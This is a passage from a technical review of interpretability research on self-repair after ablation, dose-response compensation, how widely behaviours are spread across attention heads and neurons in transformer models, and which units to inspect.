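change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

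Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the ablation removes 0.51, for a net loss of 0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component's output has changed.

The size of this effect depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on about 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to LayerNorm, but they averaged LayerNorm's repair as a share of the head's direct effect, capped between 0 and 100% on each token, so the 30% is a rough guide at best.

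The second mechanism is again erasure, this time by individual neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of the repair. Of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's final MLP layer, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the repairing neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Disabling a fixed list of repairing neurons would therefore probably leave most of the repair in place.

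Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer reduces whatever error remains. Several heads can correct the same error, and once the first has done so, the rest don't need to. If an investigator ablates that first head, the error is still there when later heads read the stream, so they can correct it instead.

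The backup name movers fit this description. They sometimes move names on ordinary text even when nobody has ablated anything, so their job overlaps with the name movers'. They also start moving names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and heads that track the previous token don't seem to have backups.

### Compensation as a dose response

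Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single mechanism. An ordinary ablation compares the network with and without a component. This comparison can't show whether a later component switches on after a failure or always responds in proportion to the ablated component's signal, so they vary the strength of that signal.

Four models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters) classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. The score was the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the wrong ones. In each model, one or two neurons formed the "core". Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement cut the score by 53 to 57%.

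Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. The researchers set the neuron's activation to

m + λ(a − a′)/2,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, which says nothing about which of the two statements the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has the partner's activation.

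Every standard ablation corresponds to a dose. Replacing the activation with a value v gives λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′). Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4. Zero ablation then gives a dose of 2(0 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −2 on the true statement, twice as far from the midpoint as a full reversal. On the false statement the dose is 2(0 − 4)/(2 − 6) = +2, so an ablation meant to remove the neuron doubles its signal that the statement is false. Replacing the activation with 4 gives a dose of 0 on both. In the real models, mean ablation gave doses close to 0 on average, but doses as large as 5.1 in either direction on individual pairs whose activations were nearly equal.

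The next step is to measure what a later component contributes at each dose. With the core held at dose λ, the researchers replace the later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they have dosed the core in the same way. The resulting drop in score is the contribution, E. A positive E means that the component supports the correct verdict and a negative E means that it opposes it. They found that E follows an approximately straight line:

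E(λ) = own + γλ.

At λ = 0 the core has the same activation on both statements, so *own* measures the component's contribution from information elsewhere. The slope γ measures its contribution due to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A component with a positive slope is a relay.

Take a neuron in the last layer of Mistral that promotes the word "false". On true statements its fitted values are own = −0.404 and γ = −0.399. The line therefore gives

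- E(1) = −0.404 − 0.399 = −0.803 in the intact model,
- E(0) = −0.404 with the core at its midpoint, and
- E(−1) = −0.404 + 0.399 = −0.005 with the core reversed.

The measured values at the two ends were −0.771 and +0.024. In the intact model, this neuron promotes "false" more on true statements than on false ones, which lowers the score by about 0.8. This opposition weakens as the core's signal weakens. With the core set to its midpoint, the neuron would make up about 0.4 of the loss while still opposing the correct verdict.

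The researchers tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at ½ and −½. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at the new doses, and the typical error was 9% of a component's full range. This accuracy required separate own values for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each component's average.

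LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons the researchers checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping in a partner's activation doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deletion does. The same components also responded in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create the compensation.

### Telling a backup from a released opponent

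The two explanations can produce the same results in some tests and opposite results in others. Suppose the rest of a model produces a score of 3 and component A adds 1. In one version, component B adds 0.7 only when A is ablated. In the other, B always subtracts 0.7 times whatever A adds.

| Intervention | Score if B switches on | Score if B opposes A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.3 |
| Ablate A | 3.7 | 3 |
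| Ablate A, hold B at its intact output | 3 | 2.3 |
| Ablate B | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate both | 3 | 3 |

Ablating B alone distinguishes the two versions, because it changes nothing in the first and raises the score by 0.7 in the second. The other measurements are the same in both. Ablating A lowers the score by 0.3, or by 1 if B is held fixed. The interaction, which is the drop from removing both components minus the drops from removing each alone, is 1 − 0.3 − 0 = 0.7 if B switches on and 0.3 − 0.3 − (−0.7) = 0.7 if B opposes A.

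If component B is a true backup for component A, someone trying to remove a dangerous behavior has to disable both. But if B counteracts A, disabling both achieves no more than disabling A, and disabling only B makes the behavior stronger.

Some components don't fit either column neatly. A layer-24 neuron in Mistral has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093. In the intact model these nearly cancel, leaving a contribution of 0.002. The contribution is 0.095 with the core at its midpoint and 0.188 with the core reversed. In an ordinary ablation study, this neuron would look like a backup, because it appears inert until the core fails and then helps. But its response fits a steady slope, so it doesn't require a switch that turns on when the core fails. Only measurements at intermediate doses can distinguish a slope from a switch.

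The evidence for standing opposition is strongest for components that suppress the answer. In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues dosed two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and measured the ten later-layer heads from the published circuit and related work. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. Head 10.7, the negative head whose opposition Wang and colleagues had seen disappear, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response that became straight when the researchers dosed 10.7 along with the name movers.

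This kind of opposition may also plausibly serve a purpose unrelated to repair. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the training penalty for confident wrong predictions. Self-repair would then be a side effect of hedging.

The evidence is weaker for the four heads that Wang and colleagues grouped as most resembling name movers. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes indistinguishable from zero, 10.10 had a slope of only −0.02, and 9.0 can't respond to the dosed heads because it is in the same layer. This doesn't show that 10.1 and 10.6 are switches, because Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, 10.0, working, whereas Wang and colleagues ablated all three. Also, when Ahmad and colleagues used a different reference value to measure contributions, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

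An experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two kinds of component more directly. In Pythia-410M, the researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt, one after another. The backup response grew as they removed more heads, and by the tenth removal the heads that suppress copied tokens had almost entirely stopped suppressing them.

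The researchers then left the retrieval heads working but cut their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads' contribution stayed the same or fell slightly. So the backups must depend on more than their direct input from the retrieval heads, perhaps a signal that passes through other components. An indirect signal could still produce a straight line in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, since they let the effects of a dose spread through the whole network.

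Their account has other limits. The main experiments cover one task, in which the model gives a one-word true-or-false verdict. The researchers also chose the 81 components in advance because their output vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". We therefore can't infer from the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays how common either is in a whole model, and the sample would have excluded a backup that works through less readable outputs.

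The law also holds only over a limited range of doses. Beyond λ = −1 the responses level off and the straight lines fail, and ordinary ablations often fall outside the range. Mean-ablating head 9.6 did so on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Even within the range, curves through the same three fitted doses predicted the half doses better than straight lines did. The results show a smooth, nearly linear response, which is good evidence against a sharp switch in the components tested. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out components that have no coupling in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

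A substantial part of self-repair, especially in late layers, probably occurs because components that opposed the removed component stop doing so. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both found erasure in those layers. LayerNorm explains some more of it when the investigator deletes a component outright. It is still unclear whether the remaining backups respond steadily or switch on.

### Finding backups before ablating anything

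If compensation comes from a standing connection, an investigator can look for it in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the vector that a core neuron adds to the residual stream and the weights with which each later component reads the stream. They compared the result with 2,000 random draws from the same layer. Within each model, the rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82.

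The layer-24 neuron in Mistral shows why this could be useful. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model, so a scan of single components would miss it, but its alignment with the core is 13.7 standard deviations above the average for its layer.

Alignment can suggest candidates but can't confirm them. It ranks components without predicting the size of their slopes, and it doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also misses connections that run through other components or through attention patterns, which may be how the backup heads in Pythia-410M are connected. For the heads in GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.82 using the weights that determine where a head attends, but the weights that determine what a head copies showed no relationship. Alignment is about as strongly related to a component's contribution in the intact model as to its slope, so ordinary tests would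 also find many of the components it flags.

Partly reducing the core's signal offers a second check. If the law holds, lowering λ from 1 to ½ is enough to estimate a component's slope and predict its behavior when the signal is gone, without disabling anything.

Neither method would find a component that switches on only after a failure. Its slope near the intact state is zero, and its weights might show that it can do the job but not when it will. An investigator can find it directly by ablating the known components and scanning again, as Wang and colleagues did. Rushing and Nanda's results suggest looking instead for other text on which the component already does the same job. For example, an investigator could take the heads whose weights copy names and check whether each one moves names anywhere in a large sample of ordinary text.

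All of these methods start from a component that someone has already linked to the behavior. Finding one was easy in the true-or-false task, because one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the score. If thousands of components each contribute a tiny share, there may be no small group of components to adjust by degrees and no single output vector to compare with the weights.

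## How widely trained models spread a behavior

Studies of how widely models spread a behavior have each examined particular models and tasks, and their results differ greatly. Some behaviors persist when any one attention head is removed, but a few components are enough to produce some individual predictions.

### A community of heads behind copying

A language model can repeat a sequence from earlier in its prompt even if the sequence is meaningless. Researchers usually credit induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested how much of this copying the known induction heads account for. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the indirect-object study.)

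The first step was to group the heads of GPT-2 Small using only the model's weights. A head reads from the residual stream in some directions and writes to it in others, and its weights determine both. If a later head reads in the directions in which an earlier head writes, the earlier head can pass it information. The coupling coefficient measures how well the two match:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

Here W is the matrix the earlier head writes with, R is a matrix the later head reads with, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 when the directions the earlier head writes to don't overlap with those the later head reads from, and 1 when both heads use a single shared direction. If the heads' orientations were random, C² would average 1/768, because GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each pair of heads has three scores, one each for the later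 head's queries, keys and values.

Nearly half of the scores were well above chance, so scoring above chance was not enough to call two heads connected. Wang instead compared each score with others of the same kind at the same distance in layers, and kept the 1,051 most exceptional of 28,512. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped heads with unusually many connections among themselves into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. One community, with 30 heads, contained the five heads that behave most like induction heads, and those five stayed together when Wang reran the clustering with other random seeds. The clustering used no text or activations, but Wang chose this community for ablation because it contained the known induction heads.

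Each test prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The intact model's average prediction loss was 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the copy, so the difference of 12.40 nats measures copying. Wang found that mean-ablating the five induction heads removed 60.8% of this difference, and mean-ablating the whole community removed 94.7%. Ablating five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, one set at a time, removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. An investigator who found and ablated only the five induction heads would therefore leave about two-fifths of the copying intact.

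One of the other 25 heads, 4.11, tracks the previous token, and its output matches the induction heads' keys better than any other head's. Ablating it alone destroyed only 1.9% of the copying. Ablating the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5%, which is unremarkable, since ablating one of the random sets matched to them destroyed 36.1%. But ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, far more than the sum of the two separate effects, 15.4%. By the sign rule for removals, head 4.11 and some of the other 24 are redundant with each other.

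The five induction heads and the other 25 interact in the opposite direction. Their separate effects add up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% from ablating all 30 heads together. Some overlap is unavoidable once nearly all the copying is gone, but this pattern would also appear if the heads worked in two stages, with earlier heads supplying information about previous tokens and the induction heads using it. Wang writes that the community's effect far exceeds the sum of its parts, which is true for a split into three sets (the induction heads, head 4.11 and the other 24) but not for the split into two. Wang also describes the 25 as individually near-inert, though head 4.11 is the only one with a separate result in this breakdown.

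### Does group size explain the result?

Wang repeated the experiment on five more models. The table shows the percentage of copying that each ablation destroyed. The last two columns give medians for random sets as large as the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
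| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

(The 2.9% for GPT-2 Small differs from the 1.9% above because the random sets were drawn again.)

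GPT-2 Medium gives the clearest result. The five heads that look most like induction heads account for less than 5% of the copying, while a community of 47 heads accounts for almost all of it. Random sets of 47 heads account for almost none of it.

The community's size alone doesn't explain why removing it breaks copying in Pythia-2.8B. The community includes 43% of the model's heads, but when Wang ablated the same number of heads outside it (443 of 581), copying fell by only 2.9%.

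Layer position might still explain the result. The community holds more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no set of other heads can match its layer positions. Of the 443 heads in the control for layer position, 222 came from the community itself, and this control destroyed 90.5% of the copying. Losing half of the community may be enough to break copying, or losing that many heads in those layers may break it regardless of which heads they are. Either way, a list of 443 heads doesn't narrow the search much.

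The results for two other models are weaker. In GPT-2 Large, ablating the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, compared with 0.51 in GPT-2 Small, so much of the effect may be general damage. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets also destroyed most of the copying, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

Copying is spread even more widely across neurons. Wang ranked GPT-2 Small's neurons by how strongly their outputs match what the five induction heads read. Ablating the top 100 reduced copying by 0.6%. Ablating the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers.

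### Answers that no single head can flip

Similar measurements exist for models that answer questions about images. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave such models images of recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color a strawberry usually is and what color the one in the picture is. They kept only the images for which the model answered "red" to the first question and "blue" to the second. By patching activations between the two questions, they identified a small group of attention heads that promote the answer from memory. They then zero-ablated these heads at the last token and counted how often "red" flipped to "blue".

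In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating the whole group of heads flipped 68.4% of 212 answers, and 85.5% of those flips required ablating more than one head. In PaliGemma 3B, ablating the whole group flipped 95.9% of 121 answers, but only 35.3% of those flips required ablating more than one head, and one head was responsible for most of the effect.

| Model | Heads in group | Flipped by the group (%) | Flipped by the best single head (%) |
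|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 9.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 18.1 |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the architecture. But the two PaliGemma models differ from each other almost as much as PaliGemma 3B differs from Qwen-VL 7B, and the two Qwen models also differ widely. In both families, the best single head matters less in the larger model.

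The 85.5% figure is based only on whether the answer flipped, so it doesn't show partial contributions. Ablating a single head still reduced the remembered answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the heads' effects seem to add up rather than fully compensate for one another.

The study didn't ablate random heads for comparison, but it included two partial checks for general damage. Ablating the same groups of heads changed only 2.4% of Qwen-VL 7B's answers about the picture itself and 0.8% of PaliGemma 3B's. Ablating eight other Qwen-VL 7B heads, which had opposed the patched answer, flipped only 0.5% of the answers from memory.

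### A shortcut spread over heads but not over connections

Even adding the strongest heads to an intervention one after another may not remove a behavior cleanly. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and chooses among several options, each with a name and a description. The description is supposed to determine the answer. To test this, they moved each name onto another option's description. Their finetuned version of the model chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description on 58.8% of 951 synthetic questions.

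Mean-ablating any one of the 448 heads changed this name shortcut by at most 8.8 percentage points. The top ten heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect on the model's preference for the name, compared with the share of at least half predicted before the experiment.

Next they ablated the top-ranked heads together and tested the model on kinds of questions they hadn't used for the ranking. The intact model's shortcut rate on these questions was 75.0%. It fell to 66.9% without the top ten heads and to 40.6% without the top forty, while removing random sets of the same sizes left it at 73.6% and 70.0%. But removing the top forty also reduced accuracy on unaltered questions from 90.3% to 74.7%. With the top eighty removed, the shortcut rate was still 29.4% and accuracy was 41.9%, compared with 85.2% accuracy after removing eighty random heads.

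Blocking particular connections worked much better. Laya scores each option at a marker token, so the researchers stopped each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17. The shortcut rate fell from 75.0% to 19.4%, and accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90.0%. The behavior was therefore spread over many heads but passed largely through one kind of connection in a few layers.

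Ablating whole layers of heads would have missed the most important layer. Blocking the name connections in layer 16 alone cut the shortcut rate by 41.2 points on the full test sample, while ablating every head in that layer cut it by less than 5 points. Layer 16 also contains some of the strongest heads working against the name, so ablating the whole layer probably cancels out much of the effect.

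Training against the shortcut hid this route without removing it. Another version of the model, finetuned on examples with altered names, had a shortcut rate of only 11.2%. When Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' connections to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 55.9%. The names could still affect the model's output, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

### Eight components out of 46,080

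*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that predictions can be concentrated in relatively few components. Oskin trained the main model separately from GPT-2 Small but used the same architecture. The model has 46,080 components, counting each neuron and each of the 64 numbers that every attention head computes before its output goes back to the residual stream.

How concentrated a prediction looks depends partly on which total the components are measured against. Many components raise the predicted token's logit and many others lower it, and in this model the opposing contributions total about twenty times the net result. Suppose the supporting contributions total 21 and the opposing ones −20, for a net of 1. A few strong supporters can reach 90% of the net, but reaching 90% of 41, the total with signs ignored, takes far more components. In the model itself,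 the median was 53 components to reach 90% of the net and 23,971 to reach 90% of the total.

Oskin therefore also tested small sets directly, by zeroing every other component at the position where the model makes its prediction. He searched for the smallest set that kept the predicted token the same, and found one for 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of eight components. Another 12% needed no components, because the token embedding alone produced the same token. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction, and the eight with the largest direct contributions did so only 7% of the time. Across twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the sets ranged from two to sixteen components.

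Zeroing does not seem to explain the result. In a related search, Oskin replaced the missing outputs with a fixed linear prediction of what each layer normally adds, and the median was 18 components, compared with 16 with zeros.

But eight components are enough only at the final position. The rest of the sequence runs normally, so any attention components in the set can bring in information that thousands of other components computed at earlier positions. Tracing a prediction's inputs all the way back includes 1 to 3% of the model, or roughly 460 to 1,400 components. The search can also miss components that act only through others. Because it checks for the known answer at every step, it shows that a small set exists but gives no way to predict which set the model will use.

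The sets are not unique either. When Oskin started the search from random components, it usually found another set of similar size, and about a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets shared no components. This redundancy, in which either set is enough, makes small sufficient sets compatible with Wang's results, which measure what it takes to remove a behavior. A behavior also covers many prompts, and each prompt may have its own small set.

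The model gave all of these predictions a probability of at least 0.3, and less confident predictions involve more components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* likewise finds that alternative neuron circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

Some small sets of neurons do pass removal tests. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies seven neurons for copying from the prompt, nine for plural endings and nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are". Its detailed tests use prompts on which each set had already proved necessary and sufficient, and they keep a group of "always on" neurons active. The sets contain only neurons, so they don't show how many attention heads copying needs.

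### What varies by model, task and unit

Larger models may spread a behavior over more heads. The best single head matters less in the larger Qwen and PaliGemma models, and the top five induction heads matter far less in GPT-2 Medium and Large than in GPT-2 Small. But five heads are a smaller fraction of a larger model, and there are too few models to establish a trend. Oskin's sufficient sets are a different measure, and they were among the smallest in the largest models.

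How widely a behavior is spread also depends on the task. In the true-or-false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes three forms of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) within one model. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered substantially more for one form than for the other two, and no head was selective for either of those two.

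That study also ablated the six most important heads together. The effect was only 17 to 24% of the sum of their separate effects, little more than the average effect of removing one of them. The paper says the heads compensate for each other, but by the sign rule, the pattern fits better with heads that all need each other or lie along one path.

Whether a behavior looks concentrated also depends on the unit tested, such as neurons or attention heads. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), selected neurons had larger effects than matched random neurons in every comparison on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For attention heads, the random set had a larger effect than the selected set in 6 of 28 comparisons. An investigator who tested only heads could have concluded that the mechanism was more diffuse than it was.

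Copying looks concentrated again when we look at directions in the residual stream. Wang identified two directions, shared by many heads, that carry mostly positional information. Deleting them from GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream reduced copying by 92.3%, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. The intervention is crude, since it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, and by up to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models.

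The studies use different ablation methods, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Whether ablation replaces activations with zeros or with averages may matter less than expected, at least for neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of neurons are about equally necessary under either method across several models and tasks.

### Two readings of a null result

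If ablating a head changes nothing, the head may be unimportant for the behavior, or other components may be compensating for its loss. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that these possibilities have opposite implications for safety. The paper studies a chest X-ray model that might rely on annotations in the images instead of signs of disease. Zeroing the head that attended most to the annotations changed 4.9% of predictions on annotated images and 5.2% on normal ones, so it had no effect specific to annotated images.

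The researchers then zeroed three such heads together, and the changes rose to 9.8% on annotated images and 11.7% on normal ones. These results neither rule out a weak signal nor confirm redundancy, although the paper concludes that they do both. If the model hardly used the annotations, removing three heads would also cause some general damage and no effect specific to annotated images. Redundancy would become the better explanation if ablating a larger set of heads changed predictions mainly on annotated images and ablating matched controls did not. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for copying heads.

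*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a larger null result in the gene-activity model Geneformer. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another. He then tested whether attention between genes could predict which genes' activity would change when experimenters suppressed a particular gene. The intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zeroing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads left the score between 0.701 and 0.704, with no statistically significant change. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop.

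Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy distributed across the network. But the ranking measured resemblance to a database of gene regulation, not influence on the test, so the selected heads may not contribute to the score. This explanation fits the larger effect of random heads at least as well as redundancy does.

The test may also have been unable to register some of the ablations. The intact model's score of 0.704 matches the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablation experiments also measured attention in that layer, ablating later layers could not have changed the score. This would explain why zeroing every head in layer 14 did not change it at all. It might also explain why zeroing the selected heads affected the score less than zeroing random ones, since the attention that best matched known gene regulation was mostly in late layers. Zeroing the selected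 heads did change the model's outputs, 23 times as much as zeroing random heads. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study lacks a positive control, a known mechanism that the test should detect, so the null result could reflect a limitation of the test.

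## Choosing the units to inspect

Copying in GPT-2 Small requires a community of attention heads, but it also depends heavily on just two directions in the residual stream. Both descriptions are accurate, because how widely a behavior is spread depends on which units an investigator counts.

### One direction, many neurons

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, and the behavior score is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Zeroing the first neuron lowers the score by 1.8 and zeroing the second lowers it by 3.2, so both contribute to the behavior.

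The two activations also form a point on a plane, (3, 4), which an investigator can measure along other axes, such as the perpendicular unit vectors u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (−0.8, 0.6). The point's coordinate is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along u and −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0 along w. Deleting u therefore removes the whole score, and deleting w changes nothing.

A behavior can also be concentrated in one neuron but spread over several directions. Suppose the score is the first neuron's activation, and the two neurons' activations are 5 and 0. Zeroing the first neuron lowers the score from 5 to 0. But the point (5, 0) has coordinates 3 along u and −4 along w, so deleting u lowers the score by 1.8 and deleting w lowers it by 3.2.

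When many neurons contribute to a score, each one's share can be very small even though a single direction accounts for the whole score. For example, if 10,000 neurons each have an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.01, the score is 100. Each neuron supplies a ten-thousandth of that, while the direction (0.01, 0.01, …, 0.01) supplies all of it.

When the score is a weighted sum of activations, there is always a direction that carries the behavior, because the weights define one. The logit difference at the end of a transformer is almost exactly such a sum, so deleting one direction just before the logits will remove the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris", whatever produced it. Finding a direction that carries a behavior is therefore more informative if the direction is derived from something other than the score.

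### Deleting two directions

Wang chose directions mainly from the weights. Each attention head has three matrices that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. For a direction v of length 1, Wang added up how strongly all of these matrices, together with the model's input and output matrices, use that direction:

total coupling of v = Σ ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖², summed over the matrices X.

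Wang took the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals. Copying depends on where tokens are, so Wang kept the two that carried the most information about position relative to token identity. The Pythia models have no position matrix, so Wang estimated their position signal from activations on random tokens. In Pythia-160M, the two most positional directions accounted for 95.8% of copying, compared with 46% for the two with the highest totals.

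Wang deleted the directions by subtracting the stream's components along them at the input of every layer and again before the logits. The table compares this with deleting the two directions along which activations vary most and with deleting two random directions. In the table, "copying" is the percentage of copying lost, and "text loss" is the rise in prediction loss on ordinary text, in nats.

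| Model | Wang's two: copying | Wang's two: text loss | Most variable two: copying | Most variable two: text loss | Random two: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3 | 1.6 | 87.4 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5 | 3.4 | 88.5 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8 | 1.3 | 86.6 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8 | 8.1 | 42.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 | 9.7 | 78.0 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
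| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 | 8.6 | 84.5 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

Copying falls by 82 to 96%, but the Pythia results are hard to interpret. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats means that these models have almost stopped predicting text of any kind, including copied text. The effect is more selective in GPT-2, where the most variable directions remove about as much copying as Wang's but do two to four times as much damage to the prediction of ordinary text.

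Many heads use these two directions, so deleting them disrupts a shared channel rather than removing a two-part mechanism. An investigator can trace a direction v back to individual components, because the residual stream's coordinate along v is the sum of each earlier component's contribution along v. But this may just produce another long list of small contributions.

### What each unit gathers and what it loses

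Each kind of unit gathers some things together and splits or omits others.

| Unit | What one unit can gather | What it can split or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One readable step in processing a token | Facts that many neurons supply together, and anything attention does |
| Attention head | Movement of information between tokens | A job that several heads share, or a route through particular connections |
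| Direction in the residual stream | A signal that many components write or read | Which components produce the signal, and how |
| Autoencoder feature | A concept spread over many neurons | Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and relations between features |
| Parameter component (a piece of the network's weights) | A computation spread over several heads or neurons | Backups, and computations that the chosen data never exercise |

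An attention head's boundaries are set by the architecture. All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, so training puts little pressure on the network to keep each function inside one head. Laya's name shortcut, for example, was spread over many heads.

### Readable neurons can still act together

In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic illustrated the older view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Their example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

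Cammarata now argues that researchers misread this evidence. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that networks in general are already made of interpretable parts.

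In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to that essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. They tested sparsity on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialized subnetworks called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and zeroed the rest. The prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

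inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then asked how many neurons 23 other open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has many more neurons to begin with, so it needs about twenty times as many on each token. Even if every neuron is readable, an investigator of a larger model has more of them to consider together.

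Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on seemingly unrelated text, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

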